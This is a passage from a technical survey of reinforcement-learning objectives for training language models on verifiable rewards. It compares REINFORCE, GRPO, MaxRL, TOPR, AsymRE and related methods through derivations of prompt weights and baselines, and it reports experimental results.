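As the number of answers grows, this approaches 1/p, the derivative of log p. For GRPO, replacing the group's mean and standard deviation with their true values gives h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p.

| Method | Objective h | Weight at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
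|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over correct answers, unlimited samples | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Average over correct answers, M = 8 | nearly log p | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, unlimited samples | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, M = 8 | nearly 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The second and third rows differ because some groups contain no correct answer. At p = 0.1, all eight answers are wrong 43 per cent of the time, and the trainer then skips the prompt. The weight is (1 − 0.9^8)/0.1, or about 5.7. With eight answers, this weight never exceeds 8, however small p is, and GRPO's weight never exceeds √7, or about 2.6.

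Davis and Recht propose targeting log p exactly by sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of correct answers, then averaging those answers' scores. On average, this takes ten samples per correct answer when p = 0.1 and a million when p is one in a million.

They also show how to construct other objectives by choosing a desired h′ and setting b_s − a_s equal to h′(s/(M − 1)). As M grows, the resulting objective converges to h for any smooth h. For example, dividing by the group's variance instead of its standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

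### Dividing by the number of correct answers

The average over correct answers divides by the number of correct answers to each prompt separately. Many supervised trainers instead pool the correct answers to all prompts and divide by their total number, which has a different effect.

Suppose one prompt has one correct answer out of eight and another has seven. If each prompt's loss is divided by its own number of correct answers, the two prompts count equally, but if all the correct answers are pooled under one divisor, the second prompt counts seven times as much, as it does in REINFORCE. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT loss sums over a pool, so its first step follows the REINFORCE direction with rewards of 1 and 0.

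Only the step size differs, by a factor of one over the batch's average success rate. If that rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, the factor falls from 5 to 1.25, which acts like an unintended learning-rate schedule.

### MaxRL and its control variate

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, reach the average over correct answers from the opposite direction, by starting with the logarithm. Their method, MaxRL, uses the series

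log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent answers are all wrong, so one minus this term is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, which is the only term REINFORCE follows, plus half the gradient of pass@2, a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on.

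Keeping the first T terms gives the prompt weight

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

For T = M, this is the weight that Davis and Recht's formula gives for averaging over the correct answers. The basic MaxRL estimator is that average, and it is unbiased for the series cut off after M terms. Sampling more answers therefore moves the MaxRL objective closer to log p in addition to reducing noise, which is its only effect in REINFORCE.

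To reduce the noise, Tajwar and colleagues subtract a control variate, a random quantity with a known average of zero, from the estimate. They use the average of all M scores, since an ordinary baseline argument does not work when K depends on every answer in the group. Each answer's weight becomes r_i/K − 1/M, which equals the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by K.

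The paper's actual training code skips groups with no correct answer, so it drops the control variate in those groups. This changes the expected update, whose series now stops after M − 1 terms instead of M. With eight answers per group, the weight at p = 0.1 falls from 5.7 to 5.2.

The table shows results for these estimators on the one-logit model with p = 0.2 and four answers. The last column is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it does not depend on the learning rate.

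| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.160 | 0.160 | 1.00 |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out baseline | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.85 |
| GRPO | 0.265 | 0.223 | 0.84 |
| Average over correct answers | 0.472 | 0.393 | 0.83 |
| The same, with the control variate in every group | 0.472 | 0.252 | 0.53 |
| MaxRL as implemented | 0.390 | 0.343 | 0.88 |

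GRPO's division by the standard deviation barely changes the gradient's relative noise compared with using the leave-one-out baseline alone. On a single prompt, the division mostly rescales the gradient, which changes the signal and the noise by the same factor. The main effect of the division is to shift weight between prompts.

The one-logit model makes the full control variate look better than it is. Its large advantage over the version in use comes from groups in which every answer is wrong, where it makes all of those answers less likely. With only two possible outcomes, this must make the correct answer more likely, but a language model can shift the probability to other wrong answers instead. Tajwar and colleagues report that skipping these groups performed better in practice, and that their baseline generally reduced gradient variance in real models, particularly with few answers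 per prompt.

### Is the logarithm a better objective?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. They compare the choice to choosing between logistic and hinge losses in classification. With enough data, those two losses give comparable classifiers, and which one does better varies by task. They also note that log p is not the usual maximum-likelihood objective when a question has several correct answers.

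Tajwar and colleagues answer the last objection by treating the reasoning as a hidden variable and only the final answer as observed. Then p is the likelihood of the single correct answer, which many different solutions can reach, and log p is a log-likelihood for most mathematics problems. This does not by itself make log p the better objective, since the standard arguments for maximum likelihood concern recovering unknown probabilities from data. Here the desired probability of a correct answer is known to be 1 on every prompt, and every increasing h is largest at p = 1.

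Speed is a stronger argument. Suppose the one-logit model starts at a success rate of 0.001 and follows the expected gradient in very small steps. If one unit of training time is one step at a learning rate of 1, reaching a success rate of 0.5 takes about 1,013 units under REINFORCE, 63 under the ideal GRPO weight and 8 under log p. The REINFORCE gradient is nearly zero when p is near zero, so the model improves slowly until it is fairly good. Averaging over correct answers with M = 8 takes about 131 units, because the weight cannot exceed 8. A higher learning rate would also speed up REINFORCE, but it would enlarge the steps on moderately difficult prompts too.

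The experiments of Tajwar and colleagues are consistent with this. They first trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where ordinary supervised training gives the exact gradient of log p. With 1,000 classes, an untrained classifier is right about once in 1,000 guesses. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with very many samples per image, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed supervised training.

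They then trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve a million different mazes, without repeating any. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them at about 30 epochs and reached a higher peak.

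The largest runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight settings, whereas GRPO's pass@k fell at large k. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same coverage.

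These results are good evidence that the choice of h matters in practice, but they do not show that the logarithm is best, because GRPO differs from MaxRL on easy prompts as well as difficult ones. GRPO's ideal weight rises again as p approaches 1, which Tajwar and colleagues suggest may contribute to its loss of variety. Extra weight on difficult prompts can also amplify errors in the reference answers, an effect they do not measure. A problem with a wrong reference answer would usually have a very low p, so under log p it would get one of the largest weights whenever the model happened to produce that wrong answer.

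### Between the two objectives, and beyond

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, places REINFORCE and the logarithm on one scale by setting the ideal prompt weight to

h′(p) = p^(−γ)

Setting γ = 0 gives REINFORCE, and γ = 1 gives log p. Values above 1 weight difficult prompts even more heavily. With γ = 2, the weight is 100 when p = 0.1 and about 1.2 when p = 0.9.

The estimator takes the average score of the K correct answers and multiplies it by

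α_K = Γ(M + γ) Γ(K + 1) / ( Γ(M + 1) Γ(K + γ) )

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As in MaxRL, it is exactly unbiased for a truncated version of the objective. For a group of eight with one correct answer, the multiplier is 0.125 at γ = 0, about 0.39 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 4.5 at γ = 2. If all eight are correct, it is 1 for every γ.

Zheng splits the variance into a part from the random number of correct answers and a part from differences between those answers. Groups with only one correct answer (K = 1) have the noisiest direction because there is nothing to average over, and values of γ above 1 amplify these groups the most.

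*RL2ML* therefore argues that the best γ is not automatically 1. It proposes comparing values of γ at the same update length, since a larger γ otherwise looks better simply because it takes longer steps, and subtracting a penalty for noise. The gain per unit of length is

Σ v′(p) h′(p) ℓ / √( Σ h′(p)² ℓ )

where v is the evaluation metric, ℓ measures how strongly the parameters affect a prompt's success rate, and the sums run over prompts. The formula assumes that updates on different prompts do not interfere.

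By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when h′ is proportional to v′. If the metric is the average success rate, v′ = 1 and the best single step uses γ = 0, which is REINFORCE. A larger γ can then be justified only by what happens over many steps, such as the slow start from a success rate of 0.001, or by a metric like pass@k that gives more weight to difficult prompts. Zheng's argument is theoretical and does not show which value works best in training.

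### An ablation of RAFT, REINFORCE and GRPO

Xiong and colleagues compared the algorithms on about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
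| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ adds clipped importance ratios to RAFT because the trainer took several steps on each batch. Adding the ratios without clipping made RAFT worse. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations. By then its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had collapsed. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the Llama model's outputs more varied and improved later training.

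They then modified REINFORCE one component at a time on the Llama model. Removing prompts whose four answers were all wrong increased training reward by far the most. Removing prompts whose four answers were all correct had little effect. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompt. Dividing its rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing.

The importance of all-wrong prompts depends on the reward values. The experiment used 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so plain REINFORCE makes all four answers in an all-wrong group less likely without indicating what should replace them. If wrong answers had a reward of 0, the group would contribute nothing to plain REINFORCE, and removing it would change nothing except perhaps the divisor. Subtracting the group mean gives every answer in such a group a weight of zero in both cases.

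Subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from the 0/1 reward and doubling the result gives a reward of −1 or 1. On fresh samples, using −1 and 1 therefore doubles the expected gradient without changing its direction, though it does change the noise. Removing the groups in which every answer is wrong changes the direction, because the prompt weight falls from 2 to 2 − (1 − p)^(M−1), which varies with p. With four answers, the weight is 1.27 at p = 0.1 and 1.88 at p = 0.5.

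The filter that helped most reduced the weight on difficult prompts, whereas MaxRL increases it. The filter probably helped by removing noisy or destabilising updates, not by improving the objective. Repeated steps on the same batch could make such updates more harmful, since negative weights behave differently on old samples.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mostly from ignoring groups with identical rewards, but one of their own variants makes this hard to accept in full. Subtracting the group mean from the reward in REINFORCE also ignores every such group, yet it did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Reinforce-Rej differs from this variant in how it weights mixed groups. With one correct answer in four, it gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer −1, while mean subtraction gives 1.5 and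 −0.5. The ablation does not show why this difference should matter so much, and it used a single small model.

### Removing GRPO's divisors

A trainer can leave out the standard deviation if it adds little. Dr. GRPO does this and keeps only the reward minus the group mean, which restores h = p up to the factor 1 − 1/M. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper comparing such weights, calls dividing by the standard deviation unstable because it can produce very large or noisy updates.

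With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the weights is limited. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one has a weight of −2.65 under GRPO and −0.875 without the division by the standard deviation, so a grading error on an easy problem counts about three times as much. The problem is worse with graded rewards. GRPO gives two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 weights of −1 and 1, the same as it gives two answers that score 0 and 1, even though the first difference is trivial.

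The GRPO loss that Xiong and colleagues use also divides by the number of tokens in each answer. Davis and Recht's theorem does not cover this division, because the weight then depends on length as well as correctness. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty of one with 1,000 tokens, and a short correct answer gets a larger reward than a long one. The expected update therefore favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. Dividing every answer's loss by the same constant avoids this.

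### Balancing correct and wrong answers

The function h does not fully describe a method. Decugis and colleagues write the gradient for one prompt as

m_S × (average score of correct answers) − m_F × (average score of wrong answers)

and call m_S and m_F the positive and negative gradient mass. Both are √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO and 1 − p for MaxRL. The two average scores have expected values of ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p), so the masses determine the prompt weight:

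h′(p) = m_S/p + m_F/(1 − p)

Methods with very different positive and negative masses can have the same h′. Averaging over correct answers has a positive mass of 1 and a negative mass of 0, while MaxRL with its control variate has 1 − p for each, but with many samples the two methods both have h′ = 1/p. On fresh samples, the split between positive and negative mass affects only the noise if h′ stays the same.

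Decugis and colleagues found that whether a method emphasised correct or wrong answers made a large difference over long training runs. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems, using PPO's clipping. Methods that emphasised correct answers lost entropy quickly, because correct answers resemble one another. Methods that emphasised wrong answers learned fast but later deteriorated, and their changes to the network's output layer lay almost entirely along a single direction.

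Their main test of the split divides the negative mass of Dr. GRPO by a constant δ. This also changes the objective, since h′ becomes 1 − p + p/δ. At δ = 0.5, the prompt weight is 1.1 at p = 0.1 and 1.9 at p = 0.9. Some of what they attribute to emphasizing wrong answers could therefore come from emphasizing easy prompts.

A separate test kept the two masses equal and varied the emphasis on difficult prompts by setting both masses to p(1 − p)^α, up to a constant, which gives h′ = (1 − p)^(α−1). At α = 1 this is Dr. GRPO. At α = 2 the objective is p − p²/2, the same as for REINFORCE with the negative weights set to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model had about 5 per cent higher pass@k with α = 2 than with GRPO, but the analysis favoured α = 1 for the larger model. Difficult prompts can be more informative, but their gradients are noisier, and there are fewer of them as the model improves.

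Their method, FADE, changes both settings during training, lowering α from as much as 3 towards 1 as the success rate rises and increasing the weight on wrong answers when entropy falls below a target. On the smaller model, FADE reached its best pass@1 about 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weights did, and on the larger model 2,000 steps earlier. Since h keeps changing, FADE does not maximise any single function of the success rate. Its gains are hard to attribute to variance reduction, because the schedule changes the objective, the noise and the variety of outputs at the same time.

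### Allocating samples to prompts

So far every prompt has had the same number of answers. A trainer can also reduce the variance by sampling more answers for prompts with noisier gradients. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum of the prompts' variances is smallest when the number of answers to each prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of that prompt's single-sample gradient.

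The noise in the average over correct answers depends mainly on how many there are, which is about np for n samples at success rate p. If correct answers to different prompts vary equally, total variance is lowest when n is proportional to 1/√p. With 16 samples for two prompts whose success rates are 0.1 and 0.9, this gives 12 to the first and 4 to the second. Ignoring groups with no correct answer, the total variance is 20 per cent lower than with 8 samples each.

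In REINFORCE, such an allocation changes only the noise if the trainer fixes n before sampling and divides each prompt's sum by its own n. If the trainer averages over correct answers instead, the allocation also changes the objective, because n sets how many terms of the series for log p are kept. At p = 0.1, going from 8 to 12 samples raises the weight from 5.7 to 7.2.

Tajwar and colleagues name Reinforce-Ada, which allocates samples adaptively, as one of the methods most closely related to MaxRL. Both give difficult prompts more influence than REINFORCE does, but MaxRL uses the same number of samples for every prompt.

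One simple adaptive rule is to stop sampling at the first correct answer, or after M attempts, and train only on that correct answer. Its expected gradient equals that of averaging over the correct answers in a full group of M. The expected number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which is also the prompt weight. With M = 8, the average is 5.7 attempts at p = 0.1 and 1.1 at p = 0.9. The gradient is noisier because it uses at most one correct answer per prompt, but the trainer can use the saved samples for more prompts.

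The same stopping rule would bias REINFORCE. If the trainer samples until the first correct answer, with no limit, and divides that answer's score by the number of attempts, the prompt weight becomes log(1/p)/(1 − p) instead of 1. This weight is about 2.6 at p = 0.1 and 1.05 at p = 0.9. Stopping based on the rewards changes the objective, even though the loss still looks like an ordinary average.

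## Tapered and asymmetric REINFORCE: what a baseline does when the samples are old

Take again the prompt with two equally likely answers, worth 2 and 1, from the section on reward-weighted regression. The trainer collects one large batch from the sampling policy μ, subtracts a constant baseline b from every reward, and trains on that batch for as long as the objective keeps rising. If p is the model's probability of the better answer, the expected gradient for its logit is

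0.5 × (2 − b)(1 − p) − 0.5 × (1 − b)p

At the first step p = 0.5, the only value at which the baseline cancels, and the gradient is 0.25. For b up to 1, the gradient reaches zero at p = (2 − b)/(3 − 2b).

| Change to both rewards | Weights | Expected first gradient | Variance of one sample at the first step | Better answer after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 3 and 2 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 60% |
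| None | 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Subtract 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Subtract 1.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Objective has no maximum |

The last baseline is perfect if judged only by variance on fresh samples. On the stored batch, however, its gradient is 0.25 at every p, so the logit keeps growing throughout training. The objective is already unbounded for any b above 1, because the worse answer then has a negative weight. In this example the model at least ends up with the better answer, but with more than two outputs it may not.

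### The baseline as a KL term

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues work out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* what the baseline adds to the objective. Dividing π by μ inside the logarithm changes the objective only by a constant, so training on old samples maximises

E over y from μ of [ (r − b) log(π/μ) ]

= E over y from μ of [ r log(π/μ) ] + b KL(μ‖π)

The second line follows because KL(μ‖π) is the average of −log(π/μ) over μ. A positive baseline therefore rewards the model for moving away from the sampling policy, and a negative one penalises it for doing so.

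Their Proposition 3.1 also splits the first term by the sign of the reward. Let R⁺ be the total of μr over the outputs with positive rewards, and q⁺ the distribution proportional to μr on those outputs. Define R⁻ and q⁻ in the same way from the sizes of the negative rewards. The loss is then

constant + R⁺ KL(q⁺‖π) − R⁻ KL(q⁻‖π) − b KL(μ‖π)

Each update pushes the probability of good outputs up and that of bad outputs down, weighted by reward, and the baseline adds a push in the same direction, up or down, to every output in the batch.

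This also explains why the baseline has no effect on the first expected gradient. KL(μ‖π) has its minimum at π = μ, where its slope is zero. In the two-answer example, the divergence is 0.005 when p has moved from 0.5 to 0.55, but 0.51 when p reaches 0.9. So a few small steps on a batch are nearly safe with any moderate baseline, but hundreds of steps are not.

Adding 1 to the rewards in the example moves the optimum from p = 2/3 to p = 0.6. The original rewards have a total weight of 1.5 and an optimum at p = 2/3, the KL term has a weight of 1 and an optimum at p = 1/2, and the weighted average of the two optima is 0.6. The rewards of 10 and 9 from earlier sections are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a KL weight of 9, which is why training on one batch stopped at a success rate of 0.217. Multiplying r − b by the full importance ratio would remove the KL term, and the next section uses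 this correction.

### How negative weights can destroy a model

When samples are fresh, penalizing a bad answer makes the model write it less often, so the answer appears less often in later batches and the penalty weakens. A stored batch contains the answer at its original rate, so the penalty keeps its full strength however unlikely the answer has become.

For a policy with one logit per output, the expected gradient for the logit of output y is

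μ(y)(r(y) − b) − (J(μ) − b) π(y)

where J(μ) is the average reward of the sampling policy. For an output that μ never produces, the first term is zero and only the second remains. If the baseline is below the average reward, training lowers the logits of unsampled outputs. If the baseline equals the average, it leaves those logits alone. If the baseline is above the average, it raises them, whatever the outputs are.

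The clearest case is a prompt whose stored answers are all wrong, each with a weight of −1. Each update lowers the logits of these answers and raises those of everything else, most of which is not an answer. The objective doesn't limit this, and Le Roux and colleagues describe how it drives logits towards minus infinity until the model's outputs degenerate. Because a real network uses the same parameters for many prompts, damage on one prompt can spread to others.

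### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

A trainer could discard the wrong answers, which leaves reward-weighted fine-tuning with non-negative weights and its lower bound on expected reward. But the wrong answers contain information, and on difficult prompts they may be nearly all the data there is. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) keeps them and lets each penalty fade as the answer becomes less likely. The update for one stored output is

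r ∇ log π, if r ≥ 0

min(π/μ, 1) × r ∇ log π, if r < 0

A right answer gets the ordinary supervised update, while a wrong answer's penalty is multiplied by the importance ratio, capped at 1. If a wrong answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, its penalty is also a tenth as large. The cap matters when a wrong answer has become more likely, because the ratio for a long answer can be enormous.

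Truncated importance sampling, an older method, also applies the capped ratio to right answers. Its weakness is that a right answer that the model has become unlikely to write gets only a small update.

The table compares expected gradients for the one-logit model with rewards of 1 and −1. The stored batch comes from a model with a success rate of 0.2. "Naive REINFORCE" means multiplying the reward by the score without any ratio.

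| Current success rate | Gradient of expected reward | Naive REINFORCE | Right answers only | Truncated importance sampling | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

As the task gets closer to being solved, the naive gradient keeps growing while the true one shrinks. Training only on right answers slows down too early. TOPR stays much closer to the true gradient at high success rates. It also recovers about six times as fast as truncated importance sampling in the first row, where updates on other prompts may have lowered the success rate to 0.02.

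After the first step, every column except the true gradient is biased, so TOPR does change the objective. For right answers, the new objective uses the lower bound from reward-weighted regression. For wrong answers, it is exact as long as they are no more likely than they were under μ. If that holds for every wrong answer, a policy that scores higher than μ on TOPR's objective also has a higher expected reward. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded above, and that setting any positive minimum on the ratio for wrong answers would make it unbounded again.

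### Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues tested these updates on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems and 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems. They then trained for a single pass over the stored solutions, with rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty.

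On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs had no final answer in the required format. Only about a third of the stored solutions were wrong, so the average weight in the dataset was positive. But the logit formula applies to each prompt separately. On any prompt that the model got wrong more than half the time, the average reward was below the baseline of zero, so training raised the logits of unsampled outputs. Those prompts are a plausible cause of the collapse.

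PPO made little progress because most samples soon left the range in which it allows updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did better but finished well below TOPR.

Removing the wrong solutions gave stable training but substantially lower accuracy than TOPR on the full data. TOPR's advantage came mainly from problems that the model had solved rarely or never. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the original model's accuracy.

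Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning the required answer format. The grader treated any solution without the phrase "The answer is" as invalid, and about 12 per cent of the original model's outputs were invalid. Penalising these outputs teaches the model to use the phrase efficiently, whereas training on correct answers can only show it examples.

In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. TOPR raised its accuracy from 32.6 to 70.9 per cent and cut unreadable judgements from 34.2 to 0.9 per cent. If the accuracy figures count unreadable judgements as errors, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50 to 72 per cent, so the model learned more than formatting. The experiment did not include a run trained only on right answers, so we cannot tell how much the wrong examples contributed.

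Under the default settings, uncapped importance ratios performed as well as TOPR, which caps them, but their gradients grew steadily and a limit on gradient size masked the effect. With a hundredfold looser limit and a batch in which 60 per cent of the solutions were wrong, TOPR still improved on the original model, while the uncapped version ended up worse than it, with 31 per cent bad outputs.

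### The best share of right answers

A baseline changes how much of the total weight falls on right answers. With rewards of 1 and −1, a fraction p of right answers in the data and a baseline b between −1 and 1, the effective share of right answers is

p(1 − b) / ( p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b) )

A baseline of −1 gives a share of 100 per cent, because the wrong answers then have zero weight. A baseline equal to the average reward, 2p − 1, always gives 50 per cent.

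Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 solutions each, one 10 per cent correct and the other 50 per cent, and varied the baseline to obtain effective shares of correct solutions from 1 to 100 per cent. In both datasets, TOPR's accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10 to 20 per cent and fell markedly above 50 per cent. The best share on MATH was similar.

Changing the baseline can also change the total weight, which acts like changing the learning rate. But in the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the total weight is the same for every baseline between −1 and 1, and the preferred share was still low. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. For that dataset, shares of 10 to 20 per cent correspond to baselines of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the average reward of 0.

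Choosing which samples to train on worked slightly better than choosing the baseline. A later experiment with several rounds of sampling generated 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. This reached 79.6 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, against 75.4 per cent with uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce and discarding any of them hurt training.

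### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite remedy in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AsymRE, uses no ratio and relies on a low baseline for safety. Their intuition is that a model has less to learn from another policy's failures, which it might never have produced itself.

They characterise where training on one fixed batch ends, assuming exact averages and a separate logit for every output. If b is below J(μ), the final policy is

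π(y) = max( μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ, 0 ) / (J(μ) − b)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If no weight is negative, τ is zero and this is the target of a full reward-weighted fit. If b equals J(μ), all the probability goes to the output with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − b), or is divided among several if they tie. Above J(μ), the result also depends on where training started.

A three-answer example from Yao and colleagues shows the danger. The answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling policy gives them probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent, so J(μ) = 0.58. Applying the formula gives these final policies:

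| Baseline | Answer worth 0 | Answer worth 0.8 | Answer worth 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy, before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.58 |
| −1 | 19% | 68% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 87% | 13% | 0.83 |
| 0.4 to 0.58 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

With the average reward as the baseline, the best answer has the largest advantage, 0.42, but it is rare in the batch. Its probability times its advantage is 0.042, compared with 0.132 for the second-best answer, so training moves all the probability to the second-best answer. Sampling a new batch then would not help, because the model no longer produces the best answer.

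Arnal and colleagues prove that if b is below J(μ), a full fit never lowers the expected reward. For repeated rounds to reach the best answer, b must stay below a stricter limit, which is 0.4 in this example. Lowering b further is safer but slows progress. After the first round, each further round multiplies the odds of the best answer over the second-best by 1.33 at b = 0.2, by 1.25 at b = 0 and by 1.11 at b = −1.

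Their simulation with 100 actions showed the same pattern. The sampling policy's average reward was about 0.54, and the best action's was 0.999. On a single batch, raising the baseline improved the final reward until the baseline was just below 0.54, though no run exceeded about 0.89. When the baseline crossed 0.54, the final policy shrank from many actions to one. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, runs with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 settled at lower rewards than runs with baselines of 0.5 or less.

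### AsymRE on language models

For language models, Arnal and colleagues write the baseline as V̂ + δV, where V̂ is the average reward of the answers to each prompt. A negative δV lowers the baseline and favours right answers. In later papers, Yao and colleagues subtract a positive number from the average, which is equivalent to using a negative δV, while Decugis and colleagues add 0.01 to the average and group AsymRE with methods that emphasise wrong answers, which reverses the original emphasis.

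The main experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH with eight answers per prompt and rewards of 1 and −1. The model that generated the answers was updated only every 250 training steps. Accuracy on the training problems tended to rise as δV approached zero from below, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. When δV was zero or higher, both accuracies collapsed, and they collapsed sooner at larger values. In a separate comparison with Llama, all seven runs at δV = 0 collapsed, while runs at δV = −0.1 were more stable. Arnal and colleagues suggest setting δV to about −0.1 but caution that larger experiments are needed.

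Such a small shift has a large effect because the average reward is the critical value for the baseline. On a prompt with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a shift of −0.1 raises the effective share of right answers only from 50 to 55 per cent, but it changes the force on the probabilities of unsampled outputs from zero to slightly downward. The drawback is that if all eight answers are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, and the model learns to imitate them.

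These results seem to contradict those for TOPR, which did best with baselines well above the average. The importance ratio probably explains the difference. It makes TOPR's penalties fade as wrong answers become unlikely, so TOPR can put most of the weight on wrong answers. AsymRE has no such ratio, so its penalties never fade and must stay small. No experiment here tests this explanation directly by varying the baseline with and without the ratio on the same data.

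AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher test accuracy in these experiments. An outside comparison is more mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports seven-benchmark averages of 48.4 for AsymRE and 46.4 for GRPO in one off-policy setting. AsymRE scored 9 points higher on MATH-500 and about 5 higher on GSM8K, but 4.5 lower on AMC 2023, 1.1 lower on AIME 2024 and 4.3 lower on AIME 2025.

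### The shift as pessimism about reward

Cao, Yuan and Xie explain the low baseline differently in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They start from the minimal requirement that, when learning from old samples, the expected update should be zero at the optimal policy. Subtracting the average reward does not meet this requirement, because in the two-answer example it leaves a gradient of 0.25 at every p.

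They prove that, for a broad class of updates, only two designs can meet the requirement. One uses importance ratios for whole answers, whose variance usually grows exponentially with length. The other puts a KL penalty into the reward, replacing r with

r − β log(π/π_ref)

where π_ref is a fixed reference model. The derivation of AWR showed that the policy maximising reward under such a penalty makes this quantity the same for every output. Each output's penalised reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero, whatever policy produced the samples. The argument requires the model's own tokens to determine what happens next. A tool or a user with unpredictable replies would break it.

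Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the stored samples. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the combined objective is equivalent to a game. An adversary chooses a reward function that makes the new policy score as low as possible relative to μ while roughly fitting the recorded rewards, and the trainer maximises reward against that choice. The batch contains no evidence about outputs outside it, so the adversary can give them low rewards, and the model gains little by moving towards them. A simple version of this effect appears in the logit formula, where a baseline below the average lowers the logits of unsampled outputs.

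With this pessimistic shift, their guarantees no longer require the data to cover every policy that the model might learn. The trained policy does nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

The theory uses a shift that shrinks at the same rate, which comes to about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers each. The recommended shift of 0.1 for rewards of 1 and −1 corresponds to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than ten times as much. This does not show that 0.1 is too large, because the theorem is about rates and its constants may be loose. A larger gap between the theory and the original method is that Cao and colleagues analyse a version with a KL penalty, which the original AsymRE objective does not include.

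### Clipping and selective use of wrong answers

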